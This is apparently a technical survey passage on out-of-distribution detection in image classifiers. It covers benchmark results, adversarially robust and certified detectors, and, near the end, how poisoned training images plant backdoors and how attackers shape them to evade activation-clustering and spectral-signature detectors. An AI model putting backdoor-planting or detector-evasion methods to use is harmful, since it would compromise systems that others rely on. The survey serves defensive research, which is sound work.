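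The ordinary distance has another weakness on the genetic sequences. Its AUROC peaked early in training and then fell from 0.662 to 0.531 as the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score's AUROC improved with accuracy and then levelled off.

### Current scores on ImageNet

Researchers mostly compare newer detectors on ImageNet, using the protocol from Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5. The normal test images are 45,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Designers may tune their detectors' settings on the other 5,000 and on 1,763 unfamiliar images from the OpenImage-O collection.

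The near-OOD group has two collections, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories drawn from ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images, and its makers checked them by hand to exclude any that showed an object from an ImageNet category. The far-OOD group consists of textures, photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, and the rest of OpenImage-O.

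*MahaVar* gives recent scores under this protocol, averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers. Each cell shows AUROC and then FPR@95:

| Detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.708, 83% | 0.788, 74% | 0.877, 52% |
| Energy | 0.636, 86% | 0.700, 79% | 0.792, 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.663, 89% | 0.810, 76% | 0.888, 57% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.645, 85% | 0.780, 74% | 0.849, 48% |
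| Mahalanobis++ | 0.715, 78% | 0.856, 62% | 0.957, 22% |
| MahaVar | 0.730, 76% | 0.869, 59% | 0.968, 16% |

Most of the improvement comes from rescaling the feature vectors to the same length, as Mahalanobis++ does. *Mahalanobis++* reports that without this step, images with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores in one Swin transformer whatever they showed, and many unfamiliar images had short vectors. All-black and other single-colour images cause little activity in a network, so they often passed as normal too.

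That transformer was 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, but the ordinary Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of NINCO images when it used the transformer's features. The detector missed 31.3% when it used features from another vision transformer, which was 84.5% accurate. Its assumptions suited the second network better because the lengths of that network's feature vectors varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts.

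MahaVar adds a second measurement to Mahalanobis++, the variance of an image's distances to the class means. A normal image usually lies close to one class mean and far from the others, so its variance is high. An unfamiliar image tends to be fairly far from every class mean. MahaVar therefore treats high variance as a sign that an image is normal. The variance detects unfamiliar images poorly by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.599 across the five collections, but it helps a little when combined with the distance.

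Since 2018, detectors have improved most on the easier images. The original Mahalanobis detector missed 48% of iNaturalist images and MahaVar missed 16%, but on SSB-hard the share missed fell only from 85% to 76%. Detectors do much better on NINCO with larger networks. With ConvNeXt V2, a large convolutional network, Mahalanobis++ missed only 18.4% of NINCO images.

### Unfamiliar images inside ImageNet

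Test images from another collection may differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, and a detector can exploit the difference in style. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by looking for unfamiliar images among ImageNet's own validation photographs.

Two annotators independently examined 2,597 photographs to which a recent relabelling project had assigned none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they used a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found an ImageNet object in 962 of the photographs and could not decide on another 980. The remaining 655 show something identifiable that does not belong to any ImageNet class. One of these shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

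Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on eight networks. The best of the 168 combinations, a relative version of Mahalanobis++ on the 6.7-billion-parameter network DINOv3, still missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. Detectors from the Mahalanobis family did best on six of the eight networks, though usually by a small margin.

Results on older test sets are very different. The next table shows FPR@95 for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, paired with whichever of the 21 detectors did best on each test set. The last column uses small samples from which NINCO's makers removed every image containing an ImageNet object.

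| Unfamiliar images | Full collection | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Average of 11 older collections | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | – |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | – |

Cleaning lowered the figure for all 11 older collections. If a supposedly unfamiliar photograph contains an ImageNet object, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Some of the reported failures were faults in the test sets. Correcting these faults improves the detectors' results on the old images and widens the gap between those results and the results on the new images.

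The new set has only 655 images, but the margin of error on FPR@95 is under four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

How the set was selected matters more. Human checkers approved every image in it under the wrong label during ImageNet's construction, so the set contains unusually confusing cases. ImageNet's training photographs presumably contain similar mistakes. If some of them show Denison barbs labelled as electric rays, a detector fitted to those photographs has been set up to accept Denison barbs. The 64.4% therefore measures performance on images that are very hard to distinguish from the known classes, and a typical stream of unfamiliar photographs would probably be easier.

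### How much depends on the network's training

Designers usually test a new detector on one or a few standard networks. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how far such results carry over to other networks. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The unfamiliar images ranged from the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

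Krumpl and colleagues then split the variation in AUROC among its causes. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. The next largest share, 21%, came from the interaction between network and detector, meaning that some pairings did better or worse than expected from the average performance of each. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33%. A detector's rank on one network is therefore an unreliable guide to its rank on another, even when the networks have the same design and training data.

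SCALE, which adjusts the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, at 5.2 out of 21. Its results varied widely, and were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers, came second at 6.5 and varied less. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that designers have tuned methods like SCALE to the standard network's activation patterns, which newer training methods change.

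The 2026 ImageNet scores in *MahaVar* fit that suspicion. SCALE did well on the ResNet-50, but its average AUROC was 0.636 on one transformer and 0.686 on the other. A related detector, ASH-S, fell to about 0.23 on both, far below chance.

A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection either. Detection improved with accuracy among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, but declined slightly above that level, with a rank correlation of −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods that blend images. These methods raise accuracy but compress the features, so the features of normal and unfamiliar images overlap more.

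They also found that softmax confidence partly detects the classifier's mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.907 when the classifier had labeled the normal images correctly and 0.677 when it had mislabeled them. GRAM scored 0.897 in both cases.

An engineer can avoid some of this problem by testing detectors on data from the place where the system will be used. Wisell and Sekeh did so for the bowel-tissue images on which the energy score had ranked normal tissue as more anomalous. They weighted each detector by its AUROC on a small labelled sample, and gave it a weight of zero if it did no better than chance. This weighting raised the combined AUROC from 0.518 to 0.763, and as few as 50 labelled examples were enough. But the sample contained the same kind of anomalies as the test, and someone guarding against unknown inputs usually doesn't have such examples.

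### The argument that distance is the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no better formula will fix these failures. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained only on known classes need not have features that reveal this.

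Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a network trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The network needed features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have most of those features too. It never learned to separate cats from dogs because doing so would not have reduced its training error.

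Li and colleagues call this problem *indistinguishable features*. To measure it in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" on features from two ResNets and two vision transformers, all ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both normal and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. They tested it on new images from the same collections. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate normal images from unfamiliar ones, and Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector.

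The oracle's failures are strong evidence that the last inner layer lacks some of the necessary information, because the oracle was trained on labelled examples of exactly what it must find. The evidence is not conclusive, since the oracle can draw only a flat boundary through that layer's features, and a detector with a curved boundary might do better. A detector that also reads earlier layers, as GRAM does, might do better too.

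The other problem is *irrelevant features*. Even when some features separate the groups, the detector must pick them out from the rest. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on normal and unfamiliar features together, then kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle.

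Choosing the components required the unfamiliar images, and components chosen for one set of images did not carry over to others. On one transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of images from ImageNet-21K, made the detector worse on textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant features using only normal data. On ImageNet-OOD, it improved detection for the two ResNets, but for the transformers it made almost no difference or made detection worse.

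A one-dimensional example shows that the better detector depends on where the unfamiliar data lie, so normal data alone can't identify it. Suppose normal and unfamiliar values follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A detector that models the normal data perfectly flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A detector with a badly wrong model, centred far below 0, in effect flags the largest values, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.86, but the wrong one would score 0.08.

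Li and colleagues saw the same effect in real features. They took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. The model became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, even though it fitted normal images less and less well.

The obvious remedy of adding a "none of these" class to the classifier also depends on guessing what will turn up. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did not do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

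### Are the features good enough after all?

This argument applies most strongly to classifiers trained on a few classes, and engineers no longer have to rely on those. A network trained on a wide range of images has had to distinguish cats from dogs, along with thousands of other things. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps, but they attribute some of the improvement to networks having already seen the "unfamiliar" categories, since ImageNet-OOD and much of the popular pre-training data both come from ImageNet-21K. Even with DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on images from the internet, they estimate that indistinguishable features cause an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

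Rozumnyi and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the reply. They used eight models which, like CLIP, match pictures to text, and compared each image with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and with a list of other names. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the ImageNet names:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, c) / ( Σ_c a(x, c) + Σ_m a(x, m) )

Here c runs over the ImageNet names, m runs over the other names, and a(x, c) is the exponential of a scaled similarity between the image and the name. A low share means the image is probably unfamiliar. Only the list of other names changed between tests. The table shows FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and its first row is the best detector that needs no such list.

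| Other names | Average of eight models | Best model (SigLIP2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from the WordNet dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 20 close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| True names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The bottom row is evidence against the idea that the features are inadequate. With the right names to compare against, SigLIP2 let through only 6% of the images that had got past every conventional detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that its features are good enough and that the list of names is what limits performance.

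This answers the objection about indistinguishable features, at least for these models, but it doesn't answer the other objection. The true names are privileged information, like the labelled images that Li and colleagues gave their oracle. Without them, detection again depends on a guess about which differences will matter.

A language model can do some of that guessing by suggesting other fish that someone might mistake for an electric ray. Its suggestions cut the average from 74.6% to 58.6%, but longer lists did not help further. The average stayed near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% when Rozumnyi and colleagues used every name the model had produced. Longer lists kept helping on NINCO, whose images are less like the ImageNet classes. The average there fell from 49.9% with 5 names per class to 40.6% with 60.

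## Which training and certification methods make detectors harder to fool?

Training on attacked images makes detectors harder to fool, especially when it includes attacked outliers and starts from features that are already hard to disturb. The baseline for comparison is weak, since an adaptive attacker got 86–99% of images past Gursoy and Mansard's detector, which had no such training. The first results for this training allowed attackers only very small changes to each image, and few outside teams have checked the later results. Certificates rule out every attack that keeps its changes within a set limit, but so far the limits are small and the guarantees weak.

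### Attacking the outliers during training

Chen and colleagues, who broke three standard detectors with changes of 1/255, also proposed a defence called ALOE. It builds on outlier exposure, a training method that shows the classifier a large collection of unrelated photographs and penalises confident answers about them. ALOE attacks these outliers during training, and the normal images too. It looks for the network weights that minimise

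average over normal images of max_δ [ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of max_δ [ −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x + δ) ]

where p_k is the probability of class k, y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ is 0.5. Each max is a PGD attack within the budget. On a normal image the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. On an outlier it makes the probabilities as uneven as it can, and training pushes them back towards equality.

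The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection, minus any pictures that also appear in CIFAR. The table shows how much each part of the objective contributed on CIFAR-10 when the detector used the softmax score and both normal and OOD test images were attacked at 1/255.

| What training attacked | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (outlier exposure alone) | 0.985 | 0.251 |
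| Normal images, with no outliers in training | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| Normal images, with unattacked outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| Normal images and outliers (ALOE) | 0.983 | 0.913 |

ALOE had an AUROC of 0.913, but at the usual threshold it still let through 54% of OOD images under attack, compared with 5% without an attack. The share let through also depended heavily on the normal data. It was under 1% for traffic signs and 92% for CIFAR-100.

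Azizmalayeri and colleagues then trained and tested ALOE at a budget of 8/255. With the softmax score, its AUROC was 0.843 without an attack, 0.538 when they attacked only the OOD images and 0.287 when they attacked both the in-distribution and OOD images. A classifier trained with a different form of adversarial training and no outliers scored 0.325 when they attacked both. At this budget, training on outliers improved ALOE's detection without an attack but did not clearly make it more robust.

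### A discriminator on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed their own defence, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). A discriminator is a network that learns to tell two kinds of input apart. This one reads features from a frozen classifier that has already had adversarial training, and estimates the probability D that an input is normal. Training maximises

average over normal images of log min_δ D(f(x + δ)) + α · average over outliers of log(1 − max_δ D(f(x + δ))) + (1 − α) · average over generated features g of log(1 − D(g))

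with α set to 0.5. A second network, the generator, produces the features g from random numbers and tries to make the discriminator accept them. Training doesn't attack these generated features, because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator and further attacks made the result worse.

ATD still needed real outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it on food photographs from Food-101 and used images of house numbers to choose the best version of the discriminator. They did not use either dataset in the test.

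With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ATD had an AUROC of 0.943 without an attack and 0.693 when both normal and OOD images were attacked at 8/255. Attacking only the normal images lowered it to 0.837, and attacking only the OOD images lowered it to 0.862. The PGD attack used 100 steps. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lowered the score only to 0.688 when both kinds of image were attacked. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC with both attacked was 0.553.

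Most of the robustness came from the features. The two-sided score fell to 0.029 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the frozen robust classifier with an ordinarily trained one. It was 0.511 when they kept the robust classifier but trained the discriminator on unattacked data.

### Choosing better outliers

Anyone who trains a defence on outliers has to guess which kinds it will meet in use. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) trained two such defences, ALOE and ATD, with small ImageNet photographs as the outliers, then replaced the photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both defences got markedly worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, particularly under attack.

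A one-dimensional version of their theoretical argument shows why. Suppose normal values and real outliers follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 0 and 3 respectively, and the attacker can move any value by 0.5. If the training outliers also centre on 3, the best boundary is 1.5, and the attacker gets 16% of real outliers accepted as normal. If the training outliers centre on 6, the boundary moves to 3 and that share rises to 69%.

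RODEO therefore makes outliers that resemble the normal data. It uses the names of the normal classes to find related words, such as "nail" for "screw", or negative descriptions, such as "broken screw". An image generator partly covers a normal picture with noise, then removes the noise while CLIP steers the picture towards the new words. Mirzaei and colleagues discard pictures that still match the original class too well, then adversarially train a classifier with the remaining generated pictures as one extra class.

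RODEO was tested with attacks on both normal and anomalous test images, using a budget of 8/255, 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.932 to 0.695 under attack, while ATD scored 0.691, so generating outlier images gained almost nothing there. Generation helped more on CIFAR-100 (0.647 against 0.548), and most when the normal images were unlike ordinary photographs. On head CT scans, with a budget of 2/255, training with ImageNet photographs as outliers gave an AUROC of 0.013 under attack, while training with generated outliers gave 0.686. But on pictures of manufactured parts with small defects, RODEO scored only 0.149 at the same budget.

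### Pulling disturbed features back

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) trained their detector, AROS, without outlier images. AROS takes features from an adversarially trained classifier, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and samples from the low-probability regions to get fake outliers. Another layer then moves each feature vector z according to a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), trained so that normal and fake vectors settle at separate equilibrium points.

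Near a stable resting point, small disturbances die away. For example, if dz/dt = −(z − z*), a deviation of 1 from the resting point z* shrinks to 0.05 by time 3. Lyapunov studied this kind of stability. It doesn't alone guarantee robustness to pixel changes, because a change of 8/255 to an image may move its features too far for the layer to pull them back.

The test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and only CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, which is harder than the mixtures in the ATD and RODEO papers. When both the normal and OOD data were attacked at 8/255, AROS's AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.801 under 1,000-step PGD, and to 0.764 under the strongest attack. In the same PGD test, ALOE scored 0.161, ATD 0.371 and RODEO 0.378.

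AROS's lead warrants caution. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, AROS still scored 0.567 under attack, whereas ATD fell to 0.029 after the same kind of change. An attacker can easily shift an ordinary network's features, so adding a layer on top of them shouldn't restore much robustness. Most of the attacks on AROS followed the gradient of its final score back through the differential equation. Such attacks can stall when the gradient is a poor guide, as the first adaptive attack on local intrinsic dimensionality did. But AROS still scored 0.789 under AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradient, so stalling may not be the whole explanation. The obvious next test is the feature-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which would bypass the extra layer.

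The comparison table also seems to contain a copying error. On two scene datasets, ALOE and ATD each have exactly the same scores whether the normal data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

### Smoothing the score without retraining

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe a post-hoc method called ROSS. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and computes an existing detector's score for every copy, with high scores meaning normal. It then combines the median score m with the spread s, the median distance of the scores from m:

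score = min(m, c) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/s)

The constant c is the level that 95% of normal images exceed. An image gets a bonus only if it already looks normal and its score hardly changes under noise.

ROSS worked best on CIFAR-10 when combined with fDBD, a score based on an image's distance from the boundaries between classes. When Stoica and colleagues attacked OOD images at 8/255, smoothing raised fDBD's AUROC from 0.179 to 0.588, but the smoothed detector still let through 82% of the images.

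More noise gives more protection but worsens detection when there is no attack. With another base score, a noise level of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 with one. At a noise level of 0.25, the figures were 0.588 and 0.505. Speed isn't much of an obstacle, because a graphics processor can handle the copies together. Processing time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image.

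The attacks in the main results targeted the base score, not the smoothed score that the detector used. Stoica and colleagues argue that the base score gives the attacker a cleaner gradient at this noise level. In a small test with five noisy copies at 4/255, averaging the attack over the noise did less damage. Since the averaged attack uses more knowledge of the detector, its weaker result may only mean that it needs more development. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an attack that accounted for the detector's random sampling was stronger than ordinary PGD on two of three industrial image collections. It left AUROCs between 0.554 and 0.671 at 8/255.

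### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input up to a given size can push a score past a stated limit. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compute one with interval bound propagation. They feed the network the range of values an attacker could give each pixel and work out the resulting range at every layer.

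Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the attacker can set a and b anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Its lowest value is 0.8 − 1.8 + 1 = 0 and its highest is 1.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 1. Repeating this through the network gives an upper limit u_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence can then never exceed

max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

With ten classes and an upper limit of 1 on every difference between two class scores, the confidence can be at most 0.23. The ranges are often too wide because the calculation allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even when no single image could cause that. Training therefore has to narrow them, which GOOD does by penalising the upper limits on a training set of 50 million outlier images.

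For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guaranteed that confidence in every CIFAR-10 class would stay below 22.7% if no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, about 2.6/255. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and other OOD images have their own limits, which may be too high to be useful. GOOD doesn't protect normal images, so an attacker can still cause false alarms.

Enforcing the limit on every outlier worsens ordinary detection, because some of the images used as outliers in training show CIFAR-10 objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore offer versions that enforce it only on the easier outliers, such as the easiest 80%.

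*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reduces the cost by leaving the main classifier alone. Its method, ProoD, adds a separate certified discriminator that estimates the probability q that the input is normal, and mixes the classifier's answer with an even spread over the K classes:

p(class) = q · p_classifier(class) + (1 − q)/K

If the certificate shows that q stays below 0.3, confidence with ten classes can't exceed 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, whatever the attacker does to the main classifier.

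*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) independently compares these guarantees at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on unmodified normal images with the highest confidence the certificate allows on each OOD image, was 0.575 for GOOD and 0.596 for ProoD. GOOD also had lower classification accuracy, at 90.1% against 95.5% for ProoD, although the two used different networks. At the usual threshold, ProoD's certificate left open the possibility of a successful attack on every OOD image, and GOOD's did so for 72% of them.

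Franco and colleagues' method, DISTRO, puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier. This raised the AUROC under attack from 0.642 to 0.832, but the guaranteed AUROC stayed at 0.595. The score under attack may overstate the method's robustness, because the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge.

Franco and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) recommends the technique because it works with networks of any size. An average over noise can't change abruptly, and Franco and colleagues prove that its confidence rises by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of total distance, where σ is the noise level. They used a σ of 0.12, which gives a limit of 6.6 per unit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR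 image by 0.01 covers a total distance of 0.55, so the bound allows confidence to rise by 3.7. Because confidence only ranges from 0 to 1, the bound rules out no change in confidence at that distance.

The guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for smoothing is weak evidence of robustness at a budget of 0.01, because the certified distance varies from image to image. Images that couldn't be certified also received a confidence of 0, which raises the guaranteed AUROC when those images are OOD.

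Smoothing is also slow. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names computing time as the technique's main weakness. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites several results suggesting that the largest certifiable distance shrinks towards zero as the number of input values grows, which would make larger images harder to certify.

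### Scores, budgets and retests

Few of these results have been checked independently. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested ALOE, and Franco and colleagues retested GOOD and ProoD. Mirzaei and Mathis retested ATD, but Mirzaei had written the RODEO paper with three of ATD's designers. RODEO's own first author retested it, and none of the papers discussed here retests AROS, ROSS or DISTRO.

All the figures below are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The OOD datasets differ between papers, and attacks on both normal and OOD images are much harsher than attacks on OOD images alone.

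| Method | No attack | Attacked | Budget and target | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE, designers' test | 0.983 | 0.913 | 1/255, both sides | 80 Million Tiny Images |
| ALOE, retest | 0.843 | 0.287 | 8/255, both sides | Outlier photographs |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.693 | 8/255, both sides | Food photographs; house numbers for model selection |
| RODEO | 0.932 | 0.695 | 8/255, both sides | Generated outliers, from a pre-trained image generator and CLIP |
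| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 8/255, both sides | None; samples fake features |
| ROSS with fDBD | 0.866 | 0.588 | 8/255, OOD only | None |
| GOOD | 0.931 | 0.781 (guaranteed 0.575) | 0.01, OOD only | 50 million outlier images |
| ProoD | 0.987 | 0.642 (guaranteed 0.596) | 0.01, OOD only | Outlier photographs |
| DISTRO | 0.987 | 0.832 (guaranteed 0.595) | 0.01, OOD only | As ProoD, plus a pre-trained denoiser |

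## Did feature-space detectors catch backdoored image classifiers?

Feature-space detectors caught the first backdoors almost perfectly, but attackers then designed backdoors that evaded them. Unlike the attackers in the earlier sections, someone who plants a backdoor can shape the features the detector uses. The detectors' performance depends largely on how much of the training the attacker controls.

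### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

In the simplest attack, the attacker can only tamper with the training data. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a grey pixel, to some photographs of airplanes and labels them "bird". The victim then trains a network on these images along with the clean ones. The network still recognises ordinary airplanes, because most airplanes in the data have the right label. But it also learns to associate the trigger with "bird", since that is the easiest way to fit the poisoned images.

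An attacker needs few poisoned images to plant a backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that adding 250 to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, was often enough to make the trigger work on over 90% of test images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a clean network.

The detectors in earlier sections compared each new input with normal data. Here the anomalies are already in the training data, and the defender may have no clean data to compare them with.

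Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected poisoned images to stand out because the network arrives at their label in a different way. It labels a real bird as a bird because of its beak and wings, but it labels a poisoned airplane as a bird because it has detected the trigger. Tran and colleagues add that training should amplify the trigger's effect on the features, because the trigger reliably predicts the label. Both groups found that raw pixels were not enough to separate the poisoned images.

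### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last inner layer.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups each image with the nearer of two centres.

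K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one cluster and then use it to classify the removed images. If they are airplanes with a trigger, the new network classifies them as airplanes. The cluster's score is the number of images the new network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A cluster that scores below 1 counts as poisoned. For images labelled as the digit 0, a poisoned cluster scored 0.01 and a clean one scored 15.18.

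With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It reached 100% on traffic signs and on a set of film reviews.

Another check, which takes less computation, is to compare the sizes of the clusters, since poisoned images should form the smaller one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies both methods to medical images, flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This rule would have raised false alarms on two of Chen and colleagues' clean digit classes, which split 30/70.

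### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also train a network on the untrusted data and take one class at a time. Let R(x_i) be the features of image i and R̄ the average over the class. The method subtracts R̄ from every image's features and finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the results vary most. Each image's score is

τ_i = ( (R(x_i) − R̄) · v )²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images from every class, taking 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images expected, and then retrains the classifier from scratch.

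The spectral score uses only the direction of greatest variation, unlike the Mahalanobis distance. This makes sense because the poisoned images are part of the data and create much of that variation. If the poisoned images make up a share p of the class, and their average features lie a distance D from those of the clean images, they add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages.

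Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable in this way if

D² ≥ 6σ²/p

where σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. "Separable" means that some threshold on the score misplaces less than a share p of each group. With 10% of the class poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% about 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances.

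In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues tried eight backdoors on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images per backdoor, the method missed at most seven images. With 250, it missed between 0 and 57. After retraining, the trigger worked at most one percentage point more often than on a clean network.

The method missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor weakly. With 250 poisoned images, it missed 57 when the trigger had worked 74% of the time, 24 when the trigger had worked 83% of the time, and none when the trigger had worked about 98% of the time or more. This hinted that an attacker might hide a backdoor by keeping it weak. But Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to evade their defence.

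### When the attacker trains the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training. They added a second network to predict from the classifier's features whether an image contained the trigger, and trained the classifier to fool that network while keeping the backdoor.

The table compares an ordinary backdoor with the hidden one. Success is the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class after retraining on the filtered data.

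| Network and data | Poisoned images left by spectral signatures | Success after spectral signatures | Success after activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 1.1% → 74.3% |

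The activation clustering results favor the defender, because Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster with the higher share of poisoned images.

Spectral signatures did no better than chance overall. On traffic signs, the method removed 69% of the images in the target class. Removing that many at random would have left about 31% of the poisoned images, but the method left 54% in one case and 69% in another, so it tended to rate poisoned images as more normal than clean ones.

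Both detectors found the ordinary backdoors, which came from normal training on poisoned data. A defender who has the data can therefore train a new network and use its features instead of the attacker's, but someone who downloads a finished network usually can't.

### When the attacker only supplies data

Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate clusters in feature space, while every other class forms a single cluster. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on this assumption in which the attacker controls only some of the training data and the victim trains the network. The poisoned data were designed so that the network could not rely on the trigger alone and had to combine it with the ordinary content of the image. This made the features of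 poisoned and clean images overlap much more.

They tested four detectors on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, about 3% of a class. Two were the detectors from 2018. The others were SCAn, which looks for classes that split into subgroups, and SPECTRE, a stronger variant of spectral signatures. One attack blends a faint picture into the image, and the other adds small patches. The table gives the share of poisoned images caught.

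| Detector | Six ordinary attacks, average | Six ordinary attacks, worst | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
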